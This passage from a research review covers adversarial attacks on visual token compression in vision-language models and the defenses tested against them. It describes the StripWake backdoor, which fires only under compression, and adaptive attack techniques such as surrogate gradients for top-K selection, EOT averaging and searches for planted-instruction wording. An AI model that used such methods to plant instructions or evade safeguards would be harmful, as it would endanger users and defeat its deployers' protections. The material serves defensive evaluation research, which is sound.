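They also found that compression doesn't filter out the noise. For 100 images attacked with VEAttack, they ranked the visual tokens by attention and measured how far each had moved from its original vector. The top-ranked tokens had moved the most, and the average movement fell steadily as they included lower-ranked tokens. A rule that keeps the most attended tokens therefore discards the cleaner ones. VEAttack doesn't account for compression, so this finding counts against attention-based dropping even as a defense against static noise. The finding is more compatible with GTM, which masks the tokens that most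 influence the answer.

Keeping the budget secret gives little protection. When the researchers changed the range of budgets that CAGE assumed, accuracy on VQA-v2 with VisionZip at 64 tokens stayed between 43.0% and 45.6%, compared with 53.5% under VEAttack. LLaVA scores 44.3% without any image, so under CAGE the image gave it almost no help.

CAGE's advantage was smaller on Qwen2.5-VL. With 36 tokens, average accuracy on TextVQA was 22.5% under VEAttack and 18.2% under CAGE, and on GQA the difference was about one point. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's encoder, which already merges neighboring patches, so even an ordinary attack operates on partly compressed tokens.

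### Making the system drop the evidence

The compression-aware attack (CAA) in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* targets the ranking that determines which tokens a compressed model keeps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first asked why compressed models cope worse with noise. Noise can damage the content of the kept tokens or change which tokens the model keeps. To separate these effects, they added random noise to images and ran the compressed model twice. In one run, the model ranked the noisy image's tokens as usual. In the other, it processed the noisy image but kept the tokens that had ranked highest in the clean one.

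With the clean ranking, accuracy returned almost to its level on clean images. The noise had left the content of the tokens largely usable, and most of the damage came from choosing the wrong tokens. The experiment used random noise, so it doesn't show that every deliberate attack works this way. CAGE is designed to damage content as well.

In CAA, the attacker adds noise only to the patches that the model scores as least important for the question. The noise raises their scores above those of the most important patches and erases any useful content they had. If the system keeps all tokens, the model can still find the evidence in the untouched patches, and later layers can shift attention back to it. If the system prunes after layer 2, it removes that evidence before the later layers can use it.

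In one test, LLaVA answered POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, both without compression and with FastV keeping 20% of its tokens. CAA lowered the model's accuracy from 97.75% to 91.96% without compression and from 88.42% to 36.33% with it, so the model retained 94% and 41% of its accuracy, respectively. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call the difference between these shares, here 53 percentage points, the compression sensitivity gap. The gap averaged 47.61 percentage points across three models, three benchmarks and three compression methods.

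The paper's summary compares this with 2.36% for "baseline attacks", but that figure is for random noise. The other baseline, an ordinary gradient attack on the uncompressed model, often produced a negative gap because compression weakened it. On MME, for example, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under this attack was 20.5% with all tokens and 32.7% with FastV. Compression can disrupt an attack made for the full model, as its proponents say, but the same experiments show that this is weak evidence of protection against an attack made for the compressed model.

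Two features of the setup make CAA look stronger than it might be in practice. The noise limit was 32/255, sixteen times the limit in the main CAGE tests, although the noise covered only some of the patches. The researchers also kept only questions that the model answered differently without the image. On a yes-or-no question from this set, a model that can no longer use the visual evidence tends to give the same answer as it would without the image, which is wrong whenever its answer with the unaltered image is right. This probably explains how accuracy on POPE could fall to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

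CAA also requires the user's question and full access to the model and its compression settings. A second version requires the question but no access to the target model or its settings. The attacker adds a border covering about 30% of the patches, prepares the image on a different model, and tries to make the target keep the border instead of the picture. The average gap was 29.97%. The border pixels can take any value, so this version suits cases where nobody looks closely at the image.

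### Failures that only compression causes

An attacked image can fool a compressed model for reasons unrelated to compression, since it might fool the full model too. *Still There, No Longer Seen* therefore runs each image through both. It counts a compression-specific failure when the model answers an attacked image correctly with all tokens and incorrectly after compression. Images count only if the model answered the clean version correctly both ways. If $S_K$ is the set of these images for budget *K*, and $c_i$ and $c_{i,K}$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the failure rate is

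$$\text{CSFR}_K = \frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{i \in S_K} c_i(x_i')\,\bigl[1 - c_{i,K}(x_i')\bigr]$$

where $x_i'$ is the attacked image and $c_i$ refers to the model with all its tokens.

The paper's attack, CIRA, has two objectives. The first is to reverse the encoder's ranking, so that the highest-scoring tokens fall and the lowest-scoring tokens rise. The second is to keep the displaced tokens close to their original vectors, so that the full model can still use them. Like CAGE, CIRA needs only the encoder and averages over a range of budgets.

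The next table shows average results for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, TextVQA and MME with VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge and FastV, each at four budgets from 32 to 192 tokens. Every attack used a noise limit of 4/255.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Attack success with all tokens | Compression-specific failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | encoder | 45.95% | 5.49% |
| CAGE | encoder | 50.20% | 5.92% |
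| CAA | whole model and question | 3.32% | 3.24% |
| CIRA | encoder | 6.92% | 20.35% |

CAGE harms the full model so badly that few of its failures can count as compression-specific. With CIRA's images, the full model failed on only about 7%, but compressed models failed on roughly another fifth, which a developer who tested only the full model would miss. This additional failure rate rose with stronger compression, from 12.04% at 192 tokens to 28.78% at 32. PruMerge was the most vulnerable compression method, at 31.96%, while the other three averaged between 15% and 18%.

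Both of CIRA's objectives matter. Removing the ranking objective cut the failure rate with VisionZip from 18.22% to 3.68%. Removing the other objective barely changed that rate, but it raised attack success against the full model from 6.92% to 23.10%.

A separate experiment in the paper supports the explanation that token choice causes these failures. The researchers took images on which VEAttack had produced a compression-specific failure, left the noise in place, and swapped a few of the tokens VisionZip had kept for ones it had dropped. At a budget of 64 tokens, swapping four of the least useful kept tokens for four of the most useful dropped ones repaired 38.5% of the failures, while swapping four at random repaired 18.4%. Choosing the useful tokens required knowing the correct answer, so the method can help diagnose the failures but can't serve as a defense. The experiment complements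 the clean-ranking test in the CAA paper because it uses adversarial noise.

The failure rate measures the risk that compression adds, because it counts only answers that compression makes wrong. It leaves out images that fool the full model but not the compressed one, as happened with the ordinary attack on Qwen2.5-VL. A developer who wanted the net effect of compression would have to count both kinds of case.

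CIRA's results on newer models were less consistent. On TextVQA, its failure rate on Qwen3-VL was between 31% and 50%, depending on the compression method. These rates cover only the questions that the compressed model answered correctly on clean images, which were fewer than half. On POPE, CIRA's failure rates on the same model were 5% to 11%, and CAGE did better than CIRA against PruMerge.

### Why CAA scores 48% in one paper and 3% in another

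In the CIRA paper's tests on LLaVA, CAA caused hardly any compression-specific failures, although it had far more access than CIRA. In the CAA paper, it produced a gap of 47.61%.

The different metrics explain little of this. In CAA's POPE test, the model answered 91.96% of attacked images correctly with all tokens and 36.33% after compression, so it got at least 55.6% of the images right with all tokens but wrong after compression. The paired criterion may exclude some of these because the model got the clean version wrong. Even if every image excluded for that reason were among them, the compression-specific failure rate would be at least 48%.

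The compression methods explain at most part of it. CAA manipulates the attention that text tokens pay to the image, while VisionZip, VisPruner and PruMerge choose tokens using only the image encoder. FastV uses the language model's attention, so CAA should work there, but the failure rate with FastV on LLaVA was also only about 3%.

The most likely remaining reasons are the noise limit and the choice of questions. The CIRA paper limited CAA's noise to 4/255 instead of 32/255, which may be too little to move an unimportant patch to the top of the ranking. It also drew its questions at random. A model that loses the evidence can still guess correctly on an ordinary yes-or-no question, but CAA's selection of questions made most such guesses wrong. CAA's own tests also usually matched the attack to one known compression setting, while the CIRA paper reused each image at every budget.

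CAA can work even with faint noise. On TextVQA with Qwen3-VL, it caused failures in 31% to 42% of cases at the same limit of 4/255, and it beat CIRA against FastV. No experiment varies the noise limit, the questions and the compression method one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Neither 48% nor 3% is a general measure of how vulnerable compressed models are.

### Attacks that pass a test of the full model

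Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, pursue the same goal as CIRA with a simpler method. Their attack, FATA, lowers the encoder's attention to the 64 most attended tokens of the clean image while preserving the direction of those tokens' vectors. Under attack with noise of at most 2/255, LLaVA kept 96.3% of its accuracy when it used all tokens. Of the images it answered correctly in both clean runs and under attack with all tokens, it got 22.1% wrong after compression. For CAA, the figures were 89.8% and 15.7%.

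When Yan and colleagues removed the attention objective and kept only the one that preserves the tokens, 14.5% of answers still went wrong after compression. About two-thirds of the 22.1% therefore occurs without any attempt to change the ranking, perhaps because answers from a heavily compressed model are fragile in general. CAA's 15.7% is barely above the 14.5% baseline, which fits the view that CAA needs stronger noise.

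Their compressed model also differs from a real one. After selecting or merging tokens, they filled all 576 positions with copies of the remaining tokens, so the language model received less information but a sequence of the same length. FATA may perform differently against a system that shortens the sequence.

*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes StripWake, a backdoor that works only under compression. The attacker trains the projector and publishes the resulting model. This goes beyond contextual manipulation, which doesn't change the weights, but the trigger is still a pattern in the image. The model learns to describe images normally unless both the trigger is present and the system has compressed the tokens, in which case it outputs a fixed message chosen by the attacker.

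Compression activates the attack by raising the trigger's share of the input. Suppose the trigger covers 58 of 576 tokens, or about 10%. If a compression method keeps 64 tokens and 32 of them contain the trigger, its share rises to 50%. Pruning harmless background can concentrate attention on a harmful request in the same way.

On COCO, a set of photographs for captioning, the model produced the attacker's message for 0.26% of triggered images when it processed all tokens and for 93% to 99.8% under seven compression methods. A buyer who inspected the model without compression would see almost no sign of the backdoor. Six existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.67 without compression and between 0.60 and 0.89 when the inspector compressed the images first, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The backdoor was harder to remove than to detect. After additional training on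 clean, compressed images, the attack still succeeded 53% of the time under FastV compression.

### Defending the selection step

The researchers behind these attacks also tried to stop them, mostly by making the choice of tokens harder to manipulate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two changes to VisionZip. In stability-aware selection, the system adds slight random noise to four copies of the image and scores each token by

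$$s_i = \operatorname{mean}(a_i) - 2 \cdot \operatorname{sd}(a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention the token receives in each copy and sd is the standard deviation. A token whose attention varies a lot loses rank. The other change uses a random candidate pool, in which the system takes the top 2*K* tokens and keeps a random *K* of them, so the attacker can't know exactly which ones will survive.

Both defenses helped a little. With 64 tokens on VQA-v2, CAGE had reduced accuracy from 69.3% to 43.0%. Stability-aware selection raised it to 48.4% and the candidate pool raised it to 46.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell by one point or less. With only 16 tokens, the pool made practically no difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the most stable tokens often show plain background and contain little information about the answer. The pool may also have limited effect because CAGE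 already spreads its noise over tokens that survive under larger budgets.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried removing suspicious regions before the model answers. When they removed the regions that the attacked model ranked highest, the compressed model's accuracy under CAA rose from 33.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 84.1% to 65.5%, because the highest-ranked regions usually contain the evidence. Removing random regions lowered accuracy on clean images by only about two points, but raised accuracy under attack to just 40.4%.

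Translation-consensus selection (TCS), from the CIRA paper, selects tokens that matter wherever the patch boundaries fall. It makes three extra copies of the image, shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. It then averages each token's rank over the four versions and keeps the tokens with the best average. At a budget of 32, 88% of the tokens that CIRA had pushed into the selection ranked high enough to be selected in only one version. The encoder processes four images instead of one, but the language model does no extra work.

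TCS is the only one of these defenses tested against an attack redesigned to beat it. Adaptive CIRA searches for a single noise pattern that reverses the ranking in all four versions, with the same noise limit.

| Defense | Attack and measure | Without defense | With defense | Against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-aware selection | CAGE, accuracy | 43.0% | 48.4% | not tested |
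| Random candidate pool | CAGE, accuracy | 43.0% | 46.6% | not tested |
| Removing top-ranked regions | CAA, accuracy | 33.7% | 66.9% | not tested |
| TCS | CIRA, compression-specific failures | 18.2% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Without the defense, adaptive CIRA caused failures in 17.0% of cases. TCS stopped about a quarter of these failures, compared with four-fifths for ordinary CIRA. Without the adaptive test, TCS would have seemed to nearly solve the problem. It also reduced CAGE's compression-specific failures by only a third. This is unsurprising because CAGE mostly damages tokens that are correctly ranked high.

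TCS always uses the same four shifts, which made the adaptive attacker's task easier. A system could choose the shifts at random, but the attacker could then average over many possible shifts. This technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), defeated earlier randomized defenses. The attacker could average over the random candidate pool in the same way.

A system could also try to detect attacked images and reject them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues noticed that adversarial noise spreads the encoder's attention more widely, so they measured how much of it goes to the four tokens that receive the most. A threshold set on CAGE images caught 91% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of clean images, while one set on VEAttack images caught 93% and wrongly flagged 8%. No attacker tried to keep attention concentrated while changing where it goes, which seems feasible because the score doesn't depend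 on which four tokens receive the attention.

Yan and colleagues tested three other detectors, none of which FATA was designed to evade, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A version of feature squeezing that compares the model's scores for the correct answer before and after transforming the image caught 2.4% of FATA's images, fewer than random flagging would. A detector that looks for unusual internal vectors caught 13.4%. The best detector, which tracks the image through the encoder, projector and language model, caught 49.7%.

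Another option is to avoid ranking patches by using average pooling, which combines the same groups of patches whatever they contain, so an attacker has no order to reverse. CAGE's small advantage on Qwen2.5-VL, which merges neighboring patches by position, is some evidence that this helps. But pooling removes only the weakness that selection adds. VEAttack alone still lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on GQA from 54.4% to 35.5% without any further compression.

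### Wrong answers and obedience

CAGE, CAA, CIRA and FATA succeed whenever the model gives a wrong answer, and the attacker doesn't choose which one. A wrong answer can be serious, for example if a driving system drops the tokens that show a pedestrian, but causing one is a different aim from making a model follow a planted instruction or answer a harmful request. StripWake produces a message of the attacker's choosing, but only in a model the attacker has trained.

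An attacker has to do more to make a model obey a planted instruction than to make it answer wrongly. Destroying or displacing the evidence can cause a wrong answer, but a planted instruction has to survive compression in readable form, and the model then has to act on it. Gu and colleagues' test of CAGE shows that an attack can cause wrong answers without making the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. CAGE lowered OOD-VTP's accuracy on ordinary questions by about a third but left refusals of harmful requests almost unchanged. That result is weak evidence of how well OOD-VTP would resist an attacker who used knowledge of the ranking to obtain harmful answers, because CAGE isn't designed to obtain them.

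Such an attacker would want to move the tokens that carry the request up the ranking, whereas CIRA moves the evidence down. CAA shows that noise can lift chosen patches to the top of the ranking, but the noise also erases their content. None of these papers tests whether noise can get a written instruction past a compression method and leave it legible. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, attention-guided pruning made static jailbreaks more successful even though the attacker did nothing to influence which tokens survived.

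## What compression costs, and when apparent safety is only blindness

A model that can't read an image can't follow an instruction written in it, so compression can make a model look safer just by making the image unreadable. To tell whether this is happening, a developer needs to know how much the model still gets from the image at each token budget and how well it answers with no image at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured both on LLaVA while testing CAGE, their attack on the tokens likely to survive compression.

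### Accuracy by token budget

The scores for compressed models are averages over five compression methods, on 1,000 unaltered images with questions from each benchmark.

| Visual tokens | TextVQA | VQA-v2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 57.5% | 74.5% | 60.3% |
| 192 | 56.7% | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| 128 | 55.8% | 71.8% | 55.1% |
| 64 | 53.4% | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| 32 | 48.0% | 66.8% | 49.5% |
| 16 | 40.1% | 61.6% | 46.2% |
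| No image | 10.3% | 44.3% | 21.7% |

Cutting the tokens to a third costs about one point on TextVQA and VQA-v2 and four on GQA. Below 64 tokens, TextVQA falls fastest.

LLaVA answers 44.3% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly without an image, probably because many questions about everyday photographs have a likely answer. Adding the image raises the score by 30.2 points when it is represented by 576 tokens and by 17.3 when it is compressed to 16. Compression therefore reduces the score by 17% but the image's contribution by 43%. On TextVQA, where guessing rarely works, the two reductions are closer, at 30% and 37%.

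### Why text and small details suffer

A large object spans many tokens, while a word may span only a few. Suppose a bus fills 100 of LLaVA's 576 patches and its route number fills three. A system that keeps 64 tokens at random will keep about 11 patches of the bus, but it will lose all three patches of the number 70% of the time and keep all three about once in 760 cases. A rule that chooses tokens based on the question should do better than chance, but it has little margin for error. *QCPruner* (2026) similarly explains that TextVQA, OCRBench and the chart benchmark ChartQA are sensitive to pruning because the evidence often sits in small regions.

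LLaVA's figures understate the problem, because the model reads small text poorly even with all its tokens. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du et al., 2025) compared ten compression methods on several models. On OCRBench, LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.2 out of 100 without compression and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.3. Removing two-thirds of the tokens with DivPrune lowered LLaVA's score by 2 points and Qwen's by 13. When Qwen kept only a ninth of its tokens, it scored 40.8 with DivPrune and 18.9 with FastV. Its score on POPE's questions about objects fell much less, from 87.5 to 78.3 with DivPrune and 69.2 with FastV.

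A model can answer incorrectly about an object even when compression keeps part of it. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) describes two such failures of its own method. In a kitchen scene, the method kept few tokens covering some bananas under the microwave, and the model answered "none" instead of "bananas". In a tennis picture, it kept patches of both the player's shorts and shoes, but the model wrongly answered that they were the same color.

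Work on specialized images shows where this matters in practice:

- **Documents.** *Index-Preserving Lightweight Token Pruning for Efficient Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to keep only the regions with text. Scores fell by up to 17 points for transcribing documents and 31 for extracting items such as names and totals. A pooling step that recovered missed regions cut these losses to at most about 3 and 5 points.
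- **Screens.** In *Where and How to Prune* (2026), an agent operated a phone from screenshots. Dropping half the tokens of the current screenshot lowered its average score from 0.70 to 0.66. Older screenshots contained more redundancy. *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (2026) concedes that aggressive compression discards the fine cues an agent needs to locate a button.
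- **Medical images.** *MedSTP* (2026) argues that general pruning rules don't account for the local boundaries and textures that matter in a scan. *MedARC* (2026) adds that they can miss structurally unusual regions that receive little attention. A lesion could be such a region.

Comp

ressing the agent's current screenshot would harm the system's performance most, but this is also the part of the input that most needs protection, because a planted instruction would appear there.

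### Shrinking the image instead

Simple downsampling is a serious rival to these methods. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared it with four token-compression methods on Qwen2-VL-7B, which accepts images of different sizes. To match a method that removes 75% of the tokens, they halved the image's width and height. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the model then kept 91.0% of its original performance, compared with 84.9% for VisionZip, the best of the four. Text and charts gave a more mixed picture:

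| Method | OCRBench, 75% removed | ChartQA, 75% removed | OCRBench, 89% removed | ChartQA, 89% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 64.9 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 24.8 |
| FastV | 42.0 | 58.1 | 25.9 | 32.9 |
| VisionZip | 42.1 | 66.9 | 25.1 | 48.4 |
| PruMerge+ | 33.9 | 56.2 | 22.2 | 44.2 |
| DART | 52.5 | 52.7 | 41.0 | 30.8 |

Without compression, the model scored 80.7 on OCRBench and 81.6 on ChartQA. Downsampling was best for reading in general, but at the higher compression level all four token methods beat it on charts. A chart often has a few labels surrounded by empty space, so a selective method can keep the labels sharp while downsampling blurs everything.

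Liao and colleagues then looked only at "difficult" questions, which the full model answered correctly and the downsampled one didn't. The token methods got about half of these right at 75% compression, and the researchers conclude that such methods are necessary for hard cases. The comparison is biased against downsampling, which scores zero on these questions by definition. Selecting the questions that VisionZip gets wrong would give VisionZip a zero too. The filter still helps find questions that depend on fine detail, which an overall average can hide.

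An average can also mislead when one benchmark skews it. Peng and colleagues report that dropping tokens at random beat six of eight designed methods on LLaVA-1.5. For some methods, much of random dropping's advantage comes from the Chinese version of one benchmark. With a third of the tokens, DivPrune lowered that score from 43.5 to 12.3, while random dropping lowered it only to 41.6. DivPrune beat random dropping on most of the other benchmarks.

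### Questions that hardly need the image

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly dropped 75% of the visual tokens on POPE, and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3%. The models do use the image, since without one the seven tested were only 50% to 57% accurate, about the same as guessing. But a rough impression is often enough. When they blacked out exactly the object's pixels, the models still answered that it was present in 67% to 94% of cases. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, with LLaVA-1.5 the highest.

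The models apparently infer the object from its surroundings, as a person might assume a baseball player has a glove. Several studies of compression attacks and defenses use POPE, where a stable score is good evidence that compression preserved the general scene but weak evidence that it preserved the details.

Models also rarely indicate that they can't see an image. When Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as a possible answer, six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. With heavy noise over the image, Gemma 3 and the largest Qwen3-VL chose it about 80% of the time, but four of the others almost never did. A model given compressed input may therefore answer confidently about content it never received.

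Pruning can encourage such guesses by removing tokens too early. *Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5 without pruning and tracked the tokens that FastV would have discarded after layer 2. Between 11% and 30% of them, depending on the benchmark, regained high attention in later layers. The paper argues that when pruning has already removed these tokens, the model falls back on what is likely from language alone.

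Testing at a single resolution can also give a false impression of what a model can do. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) enlarged images or placed them on a larger white canvas, which adds no information, and measured how many of a model's correct answers stayed correct. With enlarged images, an average of 89% stayed correct for Pixtral-12B and 68% for Qwen3-VL-8B. For many of the Qwen models, answers were less stable on scientific charts and geometry problems than on general benchmarks. Small differences between a full and a compressed model may therefore come partly from how patches happen to fall on the image. Testing at several sizes would help, as long as a question isn't counted as solved just because one of many attempts was right.

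### When lower accuracy looks like robustness

Zhang, Liu and colleagues use conditional robust accuracy, R/C, to separate the effect of an attack from the effect of compression. It is robust accuracy *R* divided by clean accuracy *C*, and is meant to measure the share of a model's normal performance that survives the attack. Like the gap between the two accuracies, the ratio can improve simply because clean accuracy falls.

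This happens on TextVQA. Under the ordinary attack, VEAttack, R/C rises from 34.7/57.5 = 0.60 with all tokens to 25.5/40.1 = 0.64 with 16. The smaller budget looks more robust even though the model answers fewer questions correctly under attack. Under CAGE, the ratio falls from 0.46 with all tokens to 0.35 at 64, then recovers to 0.39 at 16. From 64 to 16 tokens, accuracy under attack falls by 17% and clean accuracy by 25%, so the ratio recovers only because clean accuracy falls faster.

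Subtracting the no-image score *B* from both numbers removes much of this illusion:

$$\frac{R-B}{C-B}$$

If the model would get *B* percent of the questions right from the text alone, *C − B* is what the image adds normally and *R − B* is what it adds under attack. The ratio is the share of the image's contribution that survives. Applied to the TextVQA averages, it gives the last two columns:

| Visual tokens | R/C, VEAttack | R/C, CAGE | Corrected, VEAttack | Corrected, CAGE |
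|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 192 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With the correction, the apparent gain under VEAttack and the recovery under CAGE both disappear. The correction matters even more on VQA-v2, where guessing is more often right. With 16 tokens, LLaVA is 42.9% accurate under CAGE, slightly worse than with no image. Its R/C is still 0.70, higher than the 0.66 with all tokens, but the corrected ratio is slightly negative.

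The corrected ratio can fall below zero, because an attacked image can mislead a model on questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly. When *C* is close to *B*, a one-point difference can change the ratio a lot, so developers should also report the three scores. They also have to measure *B* for each model. Qwen2.5-VL answers only 17.0% of the VQA-v2 questions without an image, perhaps because it is less willing to guess.

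*Still There, No Longer Seen* avoids the shrinking denominator in its failure rate by excluding questions that the compressed model already gets wrong on clean images. But a smaller budget leaves fewer questions, and those that remain are probably easier to guess. Also excluding questions that the model can answer without the image would make the failure rate more informative.

### What a refusal can mean

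Refusal rates have a similar problem. After compression, a model may refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes the harm, because it can't read the request, or because it has become less likely to answer any request. An unreadable request lowers the attack success rate, as in the tests at 30 dpi or less. It can also raise the refusal rate when a study identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", since a reply that the text is unreadable might contain the same phrase.

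Harmless requests in the same form help to tell these cases apart. Suppose a developer tests 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, written in the same type on similar backgrounds:

| Effect of compression | Harmful: complied | Harmful: refused | Harmful: misread | Harmless: answered | Harmless: refused | Harmless: misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 50 | 40 | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
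| Recognizes harm better | 20 | 70 | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Can't read the image | 20 | 20 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60 |
| Refuses more of everything | 20 | 70 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 10 |

Attack success falls from 50% to 20% in all three cases. The rows for better recognition and over-refusal differ only on harmless requests, so harmful requests alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Some of the harmless requests should mention dangerous subjects, such as asking which cleaning products not to mix, because a model that refuses whenever it sees alarming words would still pass a test made up of recipes and holiday plans.

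Compression may also change refusals by giving the typed text more weight. Peng and colleagues suggest this because InternVL3-8B's score for following instructions rose from 72.2 to 79.8 when DivPrune kept 22% of its tokens. The evidence is inconsistent, since every method they tested lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score. If the effect is real, it would strengthen both typed safety instructions and harmful requests typed by the user.

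### Where moderate compression costs little

Proponents can reply that nobody has to run a model on 16 tokens, and that moderate compression saves computation with little loss of accuracy. This is true for general questions about photographs, as LLaVA's results at 192 tokens show. It can also be true for documents if a method removes only redundant content. *PixelPrune* (2026) keeps between half and about three-quarters of the tokens on seven document benchmarks, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.3 with it and 75.5 without. On a smaller model, it scored 73.7, compared with 72.8 for resizing and 59.8 for random dropping. But *ET-Prune* (2026) found that token needs vary from question to question for images with a lot of text, so a fixed budget that suits most requests can fail on a dense table. The reply is weakest for small print, detailed charts, an agent's current screen, and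 scans in which the finding may be tiny.

Compression saves less time than the token counts suggest. Peng and colleagues removed 89% of InternVL3-8B's visual tokens and timed the model on the general benchmark MME. DivPrune made the whole run 1.62 times faster but lowered the model's score from 86.4 to 75.8, while G-Prune made it 1.68 times faster and lowered the score to 70.8. Moderate compression would reduce accuracy less and presumably save less time.

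Compression that does little harm to a model's performance may also give little protection. With 192 tokens, LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA under VEAttack was 33.5%, slightly below the 34.7% with all tokens. At the setting that barely hurt reading, OOD-VTP added only about half as many refusals as at its strongest setting. PixelPrune works well on documents because it preserves the writing, which would include any planted instruction.

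Better token selection could reduce the performance lost to compression. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) had a leading model write roughly 34 questions and answers for each image, then built a set of tokens by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the answers. On separate questions, these sets clearly outperformed existing methods at the same budgets, especially on documents, charts, infographics and diagrams. Some of today's loss therefore comes from poor selection rather than the budget. The search takes about half an hour per image on a high-end graphics processor, which is too slow for practical use. It also chooses tokens that help the model answer questions about the image, and nothing in that objective would make it drop a legible instruction that an attacker had added.

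## How to test a compression defense

A compression defense can do well in a test because it removes the manipulation, because the attack was weak, or because the model can no longer read the image. An experiment would have to distinguish these cases to settle the dispute between proponents and sceptics. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects advice for testing defenses of image classifiers, and most of it applies to compression, though some additions are needed.

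### Stating the claim

Developers should first write down what the defense is supposed to prevent. Carlini and colleagues call this a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, the claim that the defense works could be refuted by almost any experiment or by none. A precise claim for token dropping might be that the model carries out a planted instruction in fewer than 1% of cases when the attacker changes each color value by at most 8/255, knows how the defense works and can query the system 10,000 times. A successful attack with a large sticker would show that the defense has limited use, but it wouldn't refute this claim.

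The attacker's goal needs the most careful definition, because wrong answers, planted instructions and harmful requests call for different attacks. For planted instructions, Chen, Tsai and colleagues set conditions for a realistic test. The user gives the model a real task unrelated to the attack, the attacker controls only the image, and the attack counts only if it produces a particular outcome, such as a specific software command. Many earlier tests left out the user's task, so the model had nothing to do other than follow the instruction in the image.

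Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A new random choice of tokens for each request meets both conditions. A fixed token budget is a poor secret because changing it also changes the model's accuracy, and an attacker might infer it by testing how small a detail the model can read.

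The claim should also specify limits on the attacker's changes and queries. For writing, the limits on changes should cover the text's size, position and area. A limit on queries can be realistic if a company monitors its service, but a limit on computation usually isn't, since most attackers who can run 100 gradient steps can also run 1,000.

### Attacking the whole system

An attack should go through the whole system the developer will deploy, including image downscaling, the encoder, token selection, the language model and any filters. Tramèr and colleagues read each defense for possible weaknesses, built an objective that a gradient search could make progress on, ran the search, then used what they learned to revise the objective and tried again.

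Top-K selection is an obstacle because a token is either in or out, which leaves no slope to follow. An attacker can hold the selection fixed for a step, but then the gradient contains no information about how to change the selection. A smooth stand-in supplies it. Let $s_j$ be the score of token *j* and θ the midpoint between the lowest score that survives and the highest that doesn't. Each token gets the weight

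$$m_j = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(s_j-\theta)/T\bigr)}$$

where *T* sets how gradual the boundary is. In the street photograph, the road sign survives with a score of 0.10 and the building drops out with 0.04, so θ = 0.07. With *T* = 0.02, the sign gets a weight of 0.82 and the building 0.18, while the traffic light, at 0.28, gets practically 1. The slope is steepest for the sign and the building, so the search concentrates on the tokens that a small change could swap.

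The attacker computes the model's answer with the real selection and uses the stand-in only for the gradient, as in BPDA. If *T* is too small, the stand-in's gradient is close to zero for almost every token, and if it is too large, the attacker optimizes against a system that partly keeps every token. An attack should count as successful only if it works with the real selection.

The attacker may also not know the token budget, the defense's random choices or the user's request. The search can average over all of them:

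$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\bigl(t \mid q_i,\, C_{K_i,r_i}(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

Here δ is the change to image *x*, within the stated limit, and *t* is the text the attacker wants. For each of *n* samples, the attacker draws a plausible request $q_i$, a budget $K_i$ and a set of random choices $r_i$, and *C* compresses the image accordingly. Averaging over random choices is the EOT technique from earlier attacks. An average can hide a failure at one budget, so researchers should report the success rate at each budget.

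Written instructions also need a search over wording, letter size and position, which works without gradients. In *Repeat-After-Me*, one language model proposes new wordings, the target model responds to each, and another model scores the responses. The best wording becomes the starting point for the next round. Before any search, average success rose from 8.7% to 31.7% when the text told the model how to begin its answer instead of asking it to carry out a task. Earlier methods that write instructions into images reached at most 18% on the commercial models, compared with at least 47% for the full search, so a test using only the earlier methods would have left little for a defense to prevent.

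The most informative test for token dropping would combine these attacks. The attacker would write an instruction into the image, then add noise that raises the scores of the tokens containing the instruction but leaves the text legible.

### Checking that the attack works

A failed attack is evidence for a defense only if the attack was any good. Carlini and colleagues give checks that can expose a bad one:

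| Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
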